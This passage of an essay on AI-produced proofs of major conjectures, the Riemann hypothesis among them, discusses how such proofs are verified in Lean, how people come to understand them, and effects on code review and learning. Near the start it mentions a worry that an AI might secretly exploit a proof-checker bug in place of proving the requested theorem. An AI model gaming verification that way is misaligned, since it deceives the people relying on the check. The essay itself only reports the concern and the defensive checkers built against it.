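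The kernel can also have bugs, and past ones let people prove that 0 = 1, from which anything follows. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might secretly exploit a bug instead of proving what they had asked for. Breitner had never seen an AI do this unless someone told it to. Even so, he wrote a checker called con-leche with a proof of its own reliability, and users now run important proofs through several independent checkers.

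Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that mathematicians had so far retracted several AI results without Lean certificates but none with one. That is strong evidence that the certified theorems are true, but it doesn't show whether anyone can explain them.

### Unique Games and an alien code

One problem is how to divide party guests between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division. Subhash Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as a large class of problems that almost everyone believes have no fast solution.

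OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, on 6 October 2026. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 major results in the same release and wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, and her first impressions are a rare record of an expert's reaction to such a proof.

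Moshkovitz found both the mathematics and the writing difficult. The proof builds an unfamiliar code through a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". The paper cites earlier work without explaining why it applies, and scatters related claims over many pages. She thought nobody could read it without help from AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component achieved, it pieced together an answer from different parts of the paper.

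Bad writing is much easier to fix than strange mathematics. In a post on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted someone who knew that Claude had written a better version of the Unique Games paper on request. That person predicted that people would read and understand the proofs, repair them if necessary, and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this would take time.

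The subject also has specialists well placed to try. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists. If she is right, people may come to understand the theorem through a very different argument from the one that first proved it.

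### A conjecture that experts soon understood

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than classical computers need. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that the answer would follow from a fact about polynomials.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) pictures such a polynomial as a dial wired to switches. Suppose the dial shows

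0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2bc + 0.1d

where each letter is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. Flipping a always moves the dial by 0.5. Flipping d moves it by 0.1, and flipping b moves it by 0.2, but only when c is on. The conjecture was that if the reading varies noticeably, at least one switch must have a noticeable influence, even if there are millions of switches.

A quantum computer's probability of outputting yes behaves like this dial, with the data as the switches. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential piece of data, then the next most influential, until the unread data has little effect on that probability. It will need more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

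Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day, the system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Lean verified it. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case only that August, read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter exposition. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) linked to their exposition by 8 November, two days after the announcement. Aaronson had known of the proof for several weeks, so the researchers' work on it probably took weeks rather than days.

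Aaronson joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture because he hadn't yet understood its proof, but he could ask people who had. This is another example of distributed understanding. People understood the proof quickly because it combined ideas that specialists already knew.

### A simpler algorithm by the time anyone saw it

People came to understand the machine-made result on the spanning-tree problem before it was published. The problem is to connect a set of towns with the least total length of cable. The best reliable method took time proportional to n × α(n), where n measures the size of the network and α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to remove the α(n) factor without using random choices.

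Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument carefully before simplifying and clarifying it. Simplifying an argument requires seeing which parts are essential, so it is better evidence of understanding than a successful check, although this account of what they did is their own.

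### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. A standard formula gives about 50,849,235, which is 1,701 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a billion is about 31,600. A schoolchild can understand this consequence, but mathematicians had sought a proof since 1859.

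Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper in ordinary language. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checkers had accepted every step.

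Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but wrote that it had far outpaced him near the end, so he may not have been able to explain the whole proof either.

Length was one obstacle. Alpöge had said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke and put the figure at 60,000. Alpöge also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary, which soon proved correct. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes two shorter versions that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic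 produced with Claude in five days. The last column below assumes a person spends one minute on each line and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Version | Lines | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 142 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 8 months |

The original proof looked far beyond what any one person could follow, but within a week it had been shortened to a length one person could read. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand.

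Rubinstein also used three AI systems to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. Its second version, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader can already see the outline of the proof and where the explanation still relies on the Lean code.

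The other obstacle is how much the reader has to know. According to reports from that week summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This is Jones's burden of knowledge in an extreme form. Several specialists may have to explain parts of the proof to each other before anyone can explain the whole. They have started to do this. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would probably take years.

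### Whether such a proof is worth having

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. In principle, someone who reads an ordinary proof can see for themselves that the theorem holds, without trusting other people. If they can only run a checker, they still depend on reasoning they haven't followed, much as Hardwig's layperson depends on an expert.

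That is a good reason to want more than a certificate, but "empty" is too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers the form that the test needs. Anyone can now rely on Miller's test without knowing why the hypothesis holds, just as researchers in Hardwig's chain could build on each other's conclusions.

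A proof that people can read can still be unreliable. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI reported problems with it within hours. Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's proof, although they could not yet read it.

### Whether people catch up

So far, these proofs seem to show only a delay in human understanding. Specialists understood one within weeks and simplified another before they published it, and the Riemann proof became much easier to study within days. A comprehension limit would require a proof that an expert could not understand even with enough time and good explanations, and nobody has shown that any of these is such a proof.

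People have also used ideas from machine proofs elsewhere. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes mathematicians who built a new counterexample after an AI refuted the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. They did almost all the work themselves, but they drew direct inspiration from the AI's argument. To use it this way, they must have understood more than that its steps were valid.

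Even so, people could fall behind simply because there are too many results, as with the imagined robot of 100,000 minds. Suppose 400 important results arrive each year and each takes two years to understand. With enough people working on them, the backlog stays at about 800 results. If 800 arrive each year but people can understand only 400, the backlog grows by 400 a year.

The pace of these results makes this a practical worry. Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The next day, OpenAI proved exactly how fast the time needed to multiply large tables of numbers must grow as the tables get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis already felt like last week's news. By 8 December there were announcements about several more major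 problems. Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, complained that mathematicians were mostly receiving huge dumps of Lean code that humans can't read.

Woit also quoted Alpöge as saying of the latest batch that the search had depended on finding the right definition, after which everything was ready. If so, one idea might replace a lot of detail, as Deutsch would predict. But Woit couldn't find the definition anywhere in a form he could read.

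Whether people clear the backlog will depend partly on what mathematicians reward. McBurnett reports that Terence Tao wants the profession to place less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding each its "right proof rather than its first proof". Thurston's experience with foliations shows that people may otherwise abandon a subject once its questions are answered, leaving unread a proof that somebody could understand. Rushed formalisation could make this worse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

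The four-colour theorem is the best evidence that the gap between checking a result and understanding it can last. Even after fifty years of work and with much better computers, mathematicians still need a machine to check hundreds of cases. There may be a short explanation that nobody has found, or there may be no explanation much shorter than the list of cases.

### Code that nobody has time to read

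Programmers face a similar problem but have weaker checks. They can rarely prove that a program is correct, so they run tests and ask colleagues to read their changes. Tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers can receive 2⁶⁴ different pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Developers submit each proposed change to a program as a "pull request", which colleagues can review. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

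That is reassuring about obvious failures. But if the number of changes doubles and the same share goes wrong, the number of bad changes doubles too. Reversals also include only the problems that someone noticed. A reviewer could approve a change without being able to explain it, and the change might work for years. The order to double output also gave developers a reason to split one change into two, so we can't tell from the study whether they did twice as much useful work.

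Suppose a team reviews 30 code changes a week and spends 20 minutes on each, or 10 hours in total. If the number rises to 60, the team must find another 10 hours, spend only 10 minutes on each change, or let AI do some of the reading. The last two options can leave the company with code that no employee understands, even if every line is simple.

Such a gap is less likely to close than one in mathematics. Many people want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but few will study an old billing program until it breaks. By then developers may have changed it hundreds of times, so an explanation that was right last year may now be wrong. Somebody could still work out how the program behaves, so the gap isn't a limit on what people can understand, but the company can depend on the program even if nobody has done so.

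### Whether AI also teaches

If AI helps people learn, individual understanding might rise along with the supply of results. Experiments suggest that this depends heavily on whether the AI does the thinking for the learner.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and they finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They then scored 50% on a quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for those who had worked without the assistant. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check code that a machine writes.

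The programmers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who had it write the code scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more. These groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with their usual notes, an ordinary chatbot, or a tutor chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers and avoided giving away answers. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had used only their notes, while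 those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the notes group.

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less. Sloman and Rabb found that people feel they understand something better when they know that others understand it, and a chatbot that always has an answer ready may strengthen this effect.

Other studies found real gains. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Harsh Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment in which about 1,200 people practised mathematics problems and then took a test. Those who read AI explanations did better than those who saw only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for people who tried each problem themselves before reading the explanation.

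Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a good interactive class in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They divided 194 physics students at Harvard into two groups. One group studied a topic at home with the tutor while the other attended the class, and the groups swapped for the next topic. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The teachers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to take students through them one step at a time.

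If the Harvard result held throughout a person's education, AI teaching could greatly raise the limit on individual understanding, as better teaching did in Mesoudi's simulation. But the experiment covered only two lessons, with tests soon afterwards, on physics that teachers already knew how to explain. No teacher can yet supply the worked solution for the newest proofs. Moshkovitz had to ask a machine what part of another machine's paper meant, and judge for herself whether the answer made sense.
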